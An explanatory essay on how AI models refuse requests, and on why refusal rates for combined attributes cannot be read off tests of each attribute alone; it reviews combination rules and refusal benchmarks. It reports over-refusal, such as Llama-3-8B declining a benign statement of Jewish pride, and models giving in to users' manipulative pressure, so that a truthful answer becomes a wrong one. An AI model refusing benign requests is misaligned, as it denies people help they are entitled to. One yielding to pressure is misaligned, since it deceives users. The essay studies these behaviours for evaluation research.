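# Predicting how AI models respond to combined safety-relevant attributes from tests of each attribute alone

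## Attributes, refusals and the prediction problem

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests. A model will usually explain how vaccines work but decline to give instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. A response in which the model declines is a refusal, and the refusal rate is the share of refusals among responses to a given kind of request. Developers measure refusal rates before they release a model, mostly for one attribute at a time, such as a topic, a language or a way of asking. Real requests combine these attributes. Someone may write in Hindi, say that she is a nurse, attach a photograph of a pill and ask about overdoses, all in one message. The prediction problem is to work out how a model will respond to such a combination from tests of each attribute alone.

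### How models come to refuse

Models learn to refuse mostly during the training that follows their initial training on text. In one common method, people compare responses, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also uses Constitutional AI, in which the model critiques and revises its own responses against written principles (Fortune, 2026).

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply in full or refuse outright. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical information. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt but refused the blunter one.

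For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", a training method that scores the response instead of the request. In the reinforcement-learning stage, where the model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that score well, each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and scores 0, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe (*s* = 1) but not very helpful (*h* = 0.1, say), so it scores 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous specifics and suggests a legitimate alternative might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and so score 0.6. Training of this kind therefore favours responses that fall between a plain answer and a plain refusal.

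Some refusals come from filters outside the model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing report published with the model, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe reads the model's internal activations and flags traffic related to cybersecurity. The filter then combines the probe's verdict with the judgment of a separate language model to decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the flagged request instead. Developers can also change how often such safeguards fire after releasing a model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Outsiders who test "the model" are therefore often testing a model plus its filters, and the model and filters may respond differently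 to a mixture of features.

### Counting refusals

A refusal rate depends on which responses the grader counts as refusals. The grading scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) runs from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a shutdown that blocks even safe neighbouring requests; a hedged or partial answer gets a 2. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) use five classes in *RefusalBench*: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (the model answers some other or narrower question), direct refusal and non-response. They gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. They collected five responses per prompt, because a model can respond differently each time, and had a panel of other language models classify each response.

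Direct and indirect refusals together made up 30.2% of the responses. Adding partial compliance and non-responses brings the figure to 47.3%. The definition of refusal also matters more for some models than for others. Nine of the 18 frontier models tended to hedge and then help on the riskiest prompts, which counts as ordinary compliance if responses are scored only as yes or no.

### Two ways to be wrong

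A model errs when it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The second error is called over-refusal, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical case as a query that sounds harmful but is benign. In an example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish and loved the Jewish people. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, declined to respond on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

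Al Hasan and Biswas define the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability that it produces unsafe output for a toxic one. Across 21 open-weight models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B over-refused 11.12% of the time and complied harmfully 0.30% of the time, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a model built for India, did badly on both, with rates of 40.70% and 11.70%. These models are small and now old, but the results are enough to establish that a high refusal rate does not imply a safe model.

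Within a single system, the two errors do trade off against each other. *RISA* (2026), which presents a method for inspecting a model's response and correcting it where needed, reports that a higher threshold for refusing slightly reduces over-refusal but can also weaken protection on harmful prompts. Researchers therefore favor scores that combine both errors. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's *J*, here the refusal rate on the riskiest prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take audio, uses the harmonic mean of the true-refusal rate and one minus the over-refusal rate. A model that refuses everything scores zero on both measures.

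Current models can have very low rates of both errors on standard tests. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 16 policy areas in seven languages, with its production filters off. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation), the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. Adding the claude.ai website's system prompt, a change to one feature of the input, raised the rate of harmless responses to 99.53% and the rate of over-refusal to 0.34%.

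### Attributes, combinations and single-attribute tests

An attribute is a feature of a request that a tester can vary on its own and that may change whether the model refuses. Examples include the system prompt, topic, framing, language, an attached image and the user's persona. A combination is a request that has two or more attributes. A single-attribute test varies one attribute and keeps the rest of the request neutral or fixed.

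*RefusalBench* is a careful attempt to isolate the effect of one attribute, the target protein. Each of its 47 sets of three prompts poses the same protein-design task for three tiers of target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a high-risk pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one from the most tightly regulated class of toxins and agents. Weidener and colleagues checked that prompt length did not differ between tiers and that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier. In the pooled results, refusals rose with each tier. The isolation is imperfect, because the phrasing and the named software also differ a little between versions in the sample set that the paper prints.

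Conditions that a tester holds fixed can affect refusal rates as much as the attributes being varied. Every prompt in the main *RefusalBench* run came with a system prompt that cast the model as a helpful computational biology research assistant. Weidener and colleagues then tried four other system prompts on 36 of the prompts and five of the models. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. For those three models, a refusal rate for "toxin targets" is hard to interpret without knowing the system prompt.

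*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined how 15 personas affect false refusals in 16 open-weight models. It lists prompt language and sampling temperature among the factors it did not explore. Nearly every study of this kind has such a list, and the effects of combining the listed attributes with the tested one remain unknown.

### The right response and the actual response

It is easy to confuse how a model should respond to a combination of attributes with how it does respond. The joint label, which is the correct safety judgement of the whole request rather than of each part, specifies how the model should respond.

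Weidener and colleagues also built a set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and their criteria show how a joint label can depend on several attributes together. Each prompt had to combine a high-risk starting protein or organism, an explicitly harmful target property, and a request for a procedure. It also had to lack any defensive or medical framing and be specific enough for reviewers to agree on the verdict. A high-risk source was not enough on its own, because prompts in the riskiest tier of the main benchmark use the same sources for a legitimate research purpose. Although the joint label of the 15 prompts was the same for all 19 models, seven models refused on all 75 tries and three refused on only one.

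Joint labels are open to dispute. Yuan and colleagues labelled whole prompts as benign, dual-use (seemingly legitimate but potentially harmful, depending on the detail) or malicious. They concede that intent can be subjective and that their classifier leaned towards the harsher label. *RefusalBench* applies Youden's *J* so that refusing requests in the riskiest tier improves a model's score, even though those requests have a research purpose. A biologist might consider the same refusals over-refusal.

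Predictability is also different from correctness. A model that refuses everything is trivially predictable and often wrong. A model that judges every combination correctly may still be hard to predict from its responses to the parts, because the correct judgement need not follow from them. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, where it says that clear rules are more transparent and predictable but often fail to anticipate every situation. The more a model weighs each request as a whole, the less rules about the request's parts will help to predict its response.

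### Two meanings of "alone"

"The refusal rate for dangerous topics" can mean two things. The first is the neutral rate, which is the refusal rate when the topic appears in an otherwise neutral request. A single-attribute test measures this rate. The second is the average rate over requests that have the topic but vary in everything else, such as the language and whether there is a persona.

The smallest case that separates the two has two attributes, each present or absent. Testing all four cells is a factorial design, an experiment that covers every combination of the levels of several factors. Suppose that a model has these refusal rates (the numbers are invented):

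| | No persona | Professional persona | Average, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary topic | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Dangerous topic | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Average, equal mix | 40% | 11% | |

The dangerous topic has a neutral rate of 80%, measured without the persona, and an average rate of 50%, taken over requests with and without it. Adding the persona raises refusals from 0% to 2% in an ordinary request, but lowers them from 40% to 11% on average over both topics.

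The average also depends on the mix of requests. If nine in ten requests about the dangerous topic carried the persona, the average rate for the topic would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, even though the model had not changed. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this when they compare refusals across demographic groups. Because models refuse toxic prompts, a group that appears mainly in toxic prompts will have a high refusal rate for that reason alone, so they recompute each group's rate as if every group had the same share of toxic prompts. The correction moved the rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. Published safety scores also usually come from a deliberately chosen mix. OpenAI built the test conversations in its GPT-5.6 system card around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent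 average traffic.

*DeflectBench* (2026) asks models to write fallacious arguments, crossing seven framings of the request with several types of fallacy. Under the direct framing, Claude refused 37.6% of requests, averaged over three types. It refused personal attacks at very high rates but accepted requests to change the subject or to answer one charge with another, so the average describes none of the three types well. Under the "coach" framing, refusals of personal attacks fell almost to zero. A tester who had measured personal attacks only under the direct framing would have expected very high refusal rates there too.

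An evaluator who wants to predict combinations has a further reason to keep the two meanings apart. The neutral rates in the invented table (0%, 80% and 2%) come from tests that contain no combination, and they don't determine the fourth cell, which is 20% but could have been 95%. The average rates do carry information about the fourth cell, but only because they were calculated from it, so an evaluator who predicts combinations from them has already tested some combinations.

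### New combinations of familiar parts

The model faces a similar problem, because its training cannot include every combination either and it has to respond to many that were not in its training. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) defines compositional generalization as the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar components. It gives the example of someone who knows "pink" and "elephant" and can immediately imagine a pink elephant. Researchers typically test for this ability by training a model on some combinations of components and testing it on all the others. A model would pass such a test if its safety training had covered drug questions in English and other questions in Hindi, and it then handled drug questions in Hindi correctly. The definition concerns correct responses, so it ties the model's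 behaviour to the joint label. An evaluator with good reason to think that a model generalizes in this way could predict its response to a new combination by working out the correct response.

Without such a reason, the evaluator has to test the combinations, and their number grows quickly. Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations, and two system-prompt settings make 224. Crossing those with the 15 personas of *No for Some, Yes for Others* and the seven framings of *DeflectBench* gives 23,520. With one prompt per combination and five responses to each prompt, an evaluator would have to collect and grade 117,600 responses for one model, even without testing images or conversations longer than one turn. Developers replace their models several times a year and adjust the filters in between, so the tests would need repeating. In practice, evaluators test each attribute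 alone and extrapolate, which always relies on a stated or unstated rule about how the attributes combine.

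## Maximum, average or sum: the rules that could predict a combination

Suppose a model refuses 2% of neutral requests, 60% of requests with attribute A alone and 30% of requests with attribute B alone (the rates are invented). An evaluator wants to predict from these three rates alone how often the model will refuse a request with both attributes. Plausible rules give answers from 45% to 97%. In the formulas below, *p*₀ is the baseline rate of 2%, *p* is 60% and *q* is 30%.

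### The rules and their arithmetic

The maximum rule predicts that the model will treat a combination like its most refused attribute:

max(*p*, *q*) = 60%

The maximum rule fits a model that reacts only to the most alarming feature of a request. The next section covers the evidence for it.

The averaging rule puts the combination somewhere between its attributes. With equal weights, the prediction is

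(*p* + *q*) / 2 = 45%

Under the averaging rule, adding a mild attribute to an alarming one, A, would make the model refuse less often than it refuses A alone. Unequal weights can give any refusal rate from 30% to 60%, so the rule makes no definite prediction until someone fixes the weights.

A third rule treats the attributes as independent causes of refusal:

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%

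Two filters would behave this way if each checked for one attribute independently of the other. A request would get through only if it passed both. The formula overcounts slightly, because the 60% and the 30% both include requests that the model would have refused anyway. Dividing the product by 1 − *p*₀ corrects this and gives 71%.

The additive rule usually works on log-odds. The odds of refusal are the refusal rate divided by the rate of all other responses, so a refusal rate of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. If each attribute adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the predicted rate *r* satisfies

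logit(*r*) = logit(*p*) + logit(*q*) − logit(*p*₀)

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The baseline odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Attribute A multiplies them by 73.5 and attribute B by 21, so both together give 0.0204 × 73.5 × 21 = 31.5, which is a refusal rate of about 97%. The rule's predictions always stay between 0% and 100%. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, follows this rule unless the analyst adds further terms. A later section discusses a possible reason from learning theory why trained models would add log-odds.

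The additive rule depends heavily on the baseline, which is hard to measure when it is low. If a model refuses two of 100 neutral requests, its true baseline could be between about 0.2% and 7%. As the baseline rises across that range, the prediction for the combination falls from more than 99% to 90%, and at a baseline of 10% it would be 85%. The rule can't be used when the measured baseline is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused none of the benign requests in Anthropic's test without a system prompt.

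### Interactions exist only relative to a rule

Suppose the evaluator tests the combination and the model refuses 85% of the time. The interaction is the gap between this result and the prediction. The table adds a fifth rule, which sums percentage points: *p* + *q* − *p*₀.

| Rule | Prediction | Interaction if the model refuses 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 45% | +40 points |
| Maximum | 60% | +25 points |
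| Independent causes | 72% | +13 points |
| Adding percentage points | 88% | −3 points |
| Adding log-odds | 97% | −12 points |

The evaluator could truthfully report that the attributes reinforce each other, weaken each other or barely interact, depending on the rule used to predict the combination. The report therefore means little unless the evaluator names the rule.

The last three rules in the table are all sums, but on different scales. The independent-causes rule adds the logarithms of the rates at which the model does not refuse. An attribute that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a refusal rate from 2% to 13%, from 50% to 88%, or from 97% to 99.6%. These increases are equal in log-odds, but in percentage points they are 11, 38 and less than 3. In genetics, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out that, given enough data, any non-linear change of scale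 turns an additive pattern into one with interactions. A large enough evaluation will therefore find interactions on almost any scale, so we learn little about the model just from finding them.

Pharmacologists have the same problem, because they can call two drugs synergistic only if the combined effect exceeds a predicted one. *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015) reviews the usual baselines. "Highest single agent" is the maximum rule, "Bliss independence" is the rule of independent causes, and "response additivity" sums the effects. In one example, two drugs have identical dose–effect curves, and 4 units of either produce 25% of the full effect. Response additivity predicts 50% for the two together and Bliss independence just under 44%, so an observed effect of 60% would count as synergy under both. But 8 units of either drug alone produce 91%, so the mixture would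 be less effective than the same total dose of one drug.

A similar check works for refusals. Suppose an attribute with a 60% refusal rate appears twice, for instance because the system prompt and the user both state the same profession. The maximum and averaging rules predict no change. Assuming independent causes gives 84%, and adding log-odds from a 2% baseline gives 99%, although the repetition adds no information. Additive rules will also overshoot whenever two attributes carry much the same information. Pharmacologists can avoid this problem by comparing doses that have equal effects, a method called Loewe additivity, but most attributes of a request have no dose.

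The choice of baseline sometimes matters less for ranking combinations than for labelling them. In *Artificial intelligence-driven identification and mechanistic exploration of synergistic anti-aging compounds*, 80% of the 50 most synergistic mixtures by Bliss independence were also in the top 50 by highest single agent.

The maximum rule is an especially poor baseline for detecting interactions. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) studies how models rate invented people with several identities on questionnaires. It criticises the common practice of reporting an interaction whenever a combination fares worse than each identity alone. In its example, a model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than the reference person and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman with both shifts is 5 points from the reference (the square root of 3² + 4²), which is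 farther than either identity alone even though the identities do not interact.

Rahul and colleagues then built 150 datasets that contained no interactions, each with 738 pairs of identities. The usual criterion, with the usual significance test, flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, while an additive baseline flagged 0.09. Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale introduced interactions, and the additive method then raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets. A refusal label is even coarser than a questionnaire scale because it reduces a whole response to yes or no.

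### An additive model of real refusals

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put 864 survey questions to 26 models, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, on topics such as domestic violence and acceptance of LGBTQ+ people. In their logistic regression, the intercept is −2.214, a sensitive question adds 0.614 to the log-odds of refusal and a MENA country adds 1.419.

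| Request | Log-odds | Predicted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute | −2.214 | 10% |
| Sensitive question | −1.600 | 17% |
| MENA country | −0.795 | 31% |
| Both | −0.181 | 45.5% |

From the same single-attribute rates, the maximum rule would predict 31% for both attributes together, and the rule for independent causes would predict 43%. The regression cannot show which rule is right, because it has one term each for question tier, framing and country and none for their combinations. Zahraei and colleagues therefore assumed additivity without testing it. They describe the three factors as "independently significant", which means that each one helps to predict refusals when the others are in the model, but the effect of one could still differ across levels of another.

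The 45.5% is also a poor forecast. On sensitive questions in English, the measured refusal rate averaged 21.8% across the 26 models when the prompt mentioned no country and 24.1% when it asked the model to imagine being a national of a country.

Other rates in the same paper suggest that a test would have found an interaction. When the prompt asked how an average national would respond, instead of asking the model to be one, refusals of sensitive questions in English fell from 24.1% to 17.6%. Keeping the original framing but switching to the national language lowered them to 16.2%. Adding the two effects in log-odds predicts 11.5% for both changes together, while the averaging rule predicts 16.9%, much closer to the measured 16.4%. These figures pool very different models, and pooling can distort an additive pattern, so they are a reason to fit the missing interaction terms but don't establish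 that averaging is the right rule.

The regression in *No for Some, Yes for Others* has the same structure, with separate terms for persona, task, phrasing and model. It supports the conclusion that model choice affects refusals more than any other factor tested. It cannot show whether a persona that raises refusals on one task raises them equally on another.

### Testing for interactions with a factorial design

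An evaluator can estimate an interaction only from data on combinations. A factorial design provides that data, so the evaluator can check whether the effect of one factor depends on another.

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a design with 32 cells to study how manipulative language affects truthfulness. The system prompt told the model to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message contained or left out each of four styles: directive control, personal derogation, conditional approval and reality denial, which is pressure to accept the user's version of the facts. Six models answered about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. An and colleagues recorded whether each answer was correct and, when the user had suggested a wrong answer, whether the model gave in. For each outcome *Z*, they fitted

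logit Pr(*Z* = 1) = β₀ + βₛ*S* + Σ βₖ*D*ₖ + Σ βₛₖ*SD*ₖ

where *S* is +1 for the satisfaction prompt and −1 for the truth prompt, and *D*ₖ is +1 if style *k* is present and −1 if it is absent. Under this coding, adding style *k* changes the log-odds by 2(βₖ − βₛₖ) with the truth prompt and by 2(βₖ + βₛₖ) with the satisfaction prompt. If βₛₖ is zero, the two changes are equal and the system prompt and the style simply add.

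For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reality denial has nearly the same effect with both prompts. Its coefficients for giving in are βₖ = 0.627 and βₛₖ = 0.036, so the style multiplies the odds of giving in by 3.3 with the truth prompt and by 3.8 with the satisfaction prompt. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coefficients are 0.103 and −0.537, so reality denial multiplies the odds by 3.6 with the truth prompt but by 0.42 with the satisfaction prompt. The average effect of 0.103 is close to zero because these opposite effects largely cancel out.

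Data from the 32 cells could also show whether two manipulative styles reinforce each other, but the equation has no terms for pairs of styles. An and colleagues fitted interaction terms for four of the ten possible pairs among the five factors and assumed that effects add in the other six.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured interactions directly in percentage points. They gave five older OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 conditions, which crossed three output formats (free, JSON and XML), three personas (none, a generic developer and an expert) and three levels of urgency. The interaction is the residual from a sum:

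*I* = *Y*(all three) − (*Y*(base) + Δ(format) + Δ(persona) + Δ(urgency))

Here *Y* is the share of problems solved and each Δ is the change from adding one constraint alone. The largest gap, −12.2 points, came from GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The sum predicted 85.4% and the model solved 73.2%. Across the eight combinations of all three constraints, the average interaction was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. An additive rule that works for one model family may therefore fail for another from the same developer.

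Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall "super-additive degradation", but the combination left GPT-4o-mini's score close to the 73.8% it achieved with no constraints. The improvement predicted from the single-constraint tests did not appear (JSON alone had raised the score to 79.3%). All eight shortfalls are also sensitive to error in the baseline score. Each prediction equals the sum of the three single-constraint scores minus twice the baseline, so a baseline measured 3 points too low would raise all eight predictions by 6 points. With 164 problems, an error of that size would not be unusual. The paper's significance tests compare pairs of conditions and do not test *I* itself. *I* is also not a pure three-way interaction, because it includes interactions between any two of the constraints.

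Summing percentage points can also fail because the total can exceed 100%. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% of the problems at baseline, and each factor alone added 20 to 30 points, so the sum for three factors would be about 120% or more. Jadhav and colleagues left the model out of the interaction analysis. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) applies the same kind of residual to prompts with typing errors and non-native English, but treats it as purely descriptive because benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling.

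Neither of these factorial studies measured refusals, but Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, did. They asked Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model from Google, to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The user either stated an identity or gave the instruction in a particular variety of English: standard English with no stated identity, African American Vernacular English or Singlish. The refusal rates were:

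| | White / standard English | Black / African American English | Singaporean / Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity stated | 20.7% | 28.9% | 18.8% |
| Variety of English only | 4.5% | 5.4% | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías fitted the data with and without interaction terms. The version with them did better on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra terms (5,649 against 5,771; lower is better). The effects of topic and stated identity were close to additive, with five of the six interaction terms statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the margins of error were wide. The way the user conveyed identity mattered much more.

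Even in this study, whether the attributes interact depends on the analysis. The gap between the Black and White columns is 8.2 points when the user states an identity and 0.9 when only the language differs, which is a clear interaction in percentage points. In pooled log-odds, the interaction is not statistically significant. It is strong again when the regression gives each sentence its own baseline difficulty, and it then cuts the odds ratio to about a quarter. The study is also weak evidence about safety refusals, because 98% of the responses it counts as refusals were evasions such as asking for the full prompt.

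For some other behaviours, sums are a fair first approximation. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found that an additive log-odds model explained a median of about 75% of the variance in answers to new prompts, with a range of 30% to 99%. Where sums fail, they may overestimate the combined effect. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), two identity cues together shifted the behaviour of three models by only about two-thirds of the sum of the cues' separate effects.

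### Patterns that no sum can fit

A change of scale can remove some interactions but not others. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the usual test, which is to draw one line for each level of an attribute and see whether the lines cross. If they do not cross, some change of scale can make the effects add. If they do, an attribute raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another, and no change of scale that preserves the order of the values can remove that reversal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to reality denial shows such a reversal, as does the professional persona in the earlier invented example, which raised refusals of ordinary requests but lowered refusals of dangerous ones.

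The purest case is exclusive-or, where the outcome depends only on whether two attributes match. Imagine a model that answers dosage questions when the user's stated profession fits the patient:

| | Patient is a child | Patient is a dog |
|---|---|---|
| User is a paediatrician | 5% | 60% |
| User is a vet | 60% | 5% |

Every row and column averages 32.5%, so neither attribute appears to matter. An additive regression would predict 32.5% for all four cells and be wrong by 27.5 points in each. Starting from the paediatrician and the child and changing one attribute at a time also leads to wrong predictions. Each change alone gives 60%, so the maximum and averaging rules predict 60% for the vet with the dog, and adding log-odds predicts 98%, but the actual rate is 5%.

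The maximum and averaging rules predict results that no additive rule can match. If A and B each raise refusals on their own, then on any scale that preserves order, adding B's effect to A's must raise the refusal rate above that of A alone. An evaluator can therefore make this comparison without choosing a scale. In the opening example, a combined rate of 60% or less rules out every additive rule, while a higher rate leaves some possible. The comparison is uninformative only when one attribute already brings refusals close to 100%.

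A sum can fit some patterns that seem to rule it out. Suppose that the baseline log-odds of refusal are −10 and that each of two attributes adds 6. The model then refuses about 0.005% of requests with neither attribute, 1.8% of requests with either one and 88% of requests with both. An evaluator with a few hundred prompts per cell would see two attributes that rarely trigger refusal alone but usually do together, and would probably conclude that the combination has an effect of its own. The additive rule holds exactly, but to predict the 88% from single-attribute tests, the evaluator would have to measure a baseline of about one refusal in 22,000 requests.

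## Harmless parts that are harmful together

Testing a model on each of two attributes alone does not show how it will respond when the attributes are harmless separately but harmful together. A photograph of a rooftop is harmless, and so is the remark "I've always wondered what falling feels like", but together they suggest that the user may be thinking of suicide. A model that handles this request well is reacting to something that neither the photograph nor the remark contains. Suppose that a model refuses 2% of neutral requests and 3% of requests with either attribute alone (the rates are invented). The rules in the previous section then predict that it will refuse only 3% to 6% of requests with both, even though an ordinary answer may be the wrong response to all of them.

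### Labelling the parts and the whole

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to label both the parts and their combinations. The Apple team paired real photographs from the web with short texts written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, producing 8,187 combinations across 15 categories of harm such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Each combination has one label for the image alone, one for the text alone and one for the two together. Usually, three trained annotators judged the text and the combination, and one of the authors judged the image.

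A label can be safe, borderline or unsafe. Unsafe content promotes or encourages harm, and a model should refuse to engage with it. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without intent to harm, as in a history lesson, and a model should give a helpful answer with some caution. Safe content has nothing to do with harm. Three labels with three possible values each allow 27 patterns, of which 17 occurred. Every combination with an unsafe text was labeled unsafe, and none with a borderline or unsafe image was labeled safe.

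### The maximum rule and the human labels

These labels can show whether the maximum rule is a good guide to the right response, before any model is tested. Here the rule predicts that the joint label will equal the more severe of the two separate labels. The test below is calculated from an appendix on annotator agreement, where Palaskar and colleagues list the number of annotator pairs for each pattern. They do not report this result themselves. Bold type marks the joint label that the rule predicts.

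| Image alone | Text alone | Together: safe | Together: borderline | Together: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | **6,809** | 240 | 126 |
| Safe | Borderline | 36 | **3,990** | 45 |
| Safe | Unsafe | – | – | **4,039** |
| Borderline | Safe | – | **2,944** | 183 |
| Borderline | Borderline | – | **1,485** | 231 |
| Borderline | Unsafe | – | – | **2,229** |
| Unsafe | Safe | – | 2,584 | **433** |
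| Unsafe | Borderline | – | 1,002 | **60** |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | – | – | **1,931** |

The rule matches 23,920 of the 28,367 annotator pairs, or 84%. It is too strict in 13% of cases and too lenient in 3%.

The table counts pairs of annotators, so a combination graded by three annotators has three times the weight of one graded by two. The 8,187 published combinations could produce at most 24,561 pairs, so the table probably includes some combinations that Palaskar and colleagues graded and later dropped. They also designed the mix so that safe, borderline and unsafe combinations would all be well represented. The 84% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary traffic, where most requests are safe in every respect and the rule would match them trivially.

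Nearly all the overly strict predictions involve an unsafe image. When the image was unsafe and the text was not, the joint label was only borderline in 3,586 of 4,079 cases (88%). A history question about a violent photograph would be a typical example. The annotators gave the image less weight than the text, whereas the maximum rule weights them equally.

Only the unsafe label matters for the decision to refuse, because a model should answer both safe and borderline combinations. A model that judged every part correctly and then followed the maximum rule would refuse 19% of the combinations it should answer (3,586 of 19,090 annotator pairs). It would answer 6% of those it should refuse (585 of 9,277).

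Ignoring the image would work better overall. An unsafe text always makes the combination unsafe, so a model that refused exactly the unsafe texts would never over-refuse. The published sample totals include 2,689 unsafe combinations but only 2,401 with unsafe texts, so the model would miss 288 (11%) of the unsafe combinations. It would make the right decision on 7,899 of all 8,187 combinations (96.5%). When Palaskar and colleagues asked 17 models to sort the combinations into unsafe and not unsafe, the most accurate, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), got 83.0% right. An overall score on this benchmark thus depends mostly on how well a model judges text. An evaluator has to look at the rarer patterns to learn whether a model can combine an image with a text.

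### What the models got wrong

The 17 models date from October 2023 (LLaVA-1.5, a small open-weight model) to October 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5). In the main test, they classified the combinations rather than responding to them. Palaskar and colleagues report accuracy by pattern for five of the models, which had to choose among all three labels. When the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, the models chose the right label about 90% of the time. When only the combination was unsafe, their accuracy was between 20% and 55%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

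Annotators found these cases no harder than others. Two annotators agreed 82.5% of the time when only the combination was unsafe, compared with 78.9% when each part was unsafe too. However, the models' low scores come from only about 40 combinations (126 annotator pairs), so each model's accuracy has a margin of error of 12 to 15 percentage points. The drop from 90% is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the five models on this pattern is unreliable.

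The models also tended to label any combination with an unsafe part too severely, including borderline combinations that deserve an answer. The maximum rule makes both errors, since it misses harm that arises only from the combination and lets one unsafe part determine the label. The rule predicts the direction of the models' mistakes but not their exact scores. A model that judged both parts correctly and then followed the rule would have scored 0% when only the combination was unsafe, but these models scored 20% to 55%. A later section explains why a learner that adds up evidence from the parts would make similar mistakes.

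Palaskar and colleagues also checked whether models that mislabelled a combination had judged each part correctly on its own. In 34% of the errors, the models had judged both parts correctly. This is the best evidence in the study that models fail at combining, since misjudging a part cannot explain those errors. In the other two-thirds or so, the models had misjudged at least one part. GPT-4o (May 2024) had misjudged both parts in 41% of its errors.

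Comparing accuracy on parts and wholes is simpler, but it is weaker evidence of a special difficulty with combining than it seems. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) correctly labelled 72.2% of the images, 80.6% of the texts and 65.4% of the combinations. If its mistakes on images and texts were independent, it would have judged both parts correctly only 58% of the time, so those mistakes alone could explain its lower accuracy on combinations. By contrast, GPT-4o labelled only 51.3% of the combinations correctly, below the 57% that the same calculation gives.

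Instructions to reason step by step helped the weaker models a little. Palaskar and colleagues told models to describe the image, summarise the text, assess the two together and then choose a label. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (January 2025), a small model from Alibaba, rose from 49.4% to 52.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already reasons before it answers, fell from 65.4% to 64.1%.

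### Refusals under two instructions

A model can recognise a request as unsafe and still answer it, so classification scores do not settle how a model will behave. Palaskar and colleagues measured refusals for two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash (September 2024) and Qwen2.5-VL-32B (March 2025). Each model responded to the combinations under an instruction that stressed harmlessness and under another that stressed helpfulness. The refusal rates were:

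| Model and instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "harmless" | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "helpful" | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, "harmless" | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, "helpful" | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

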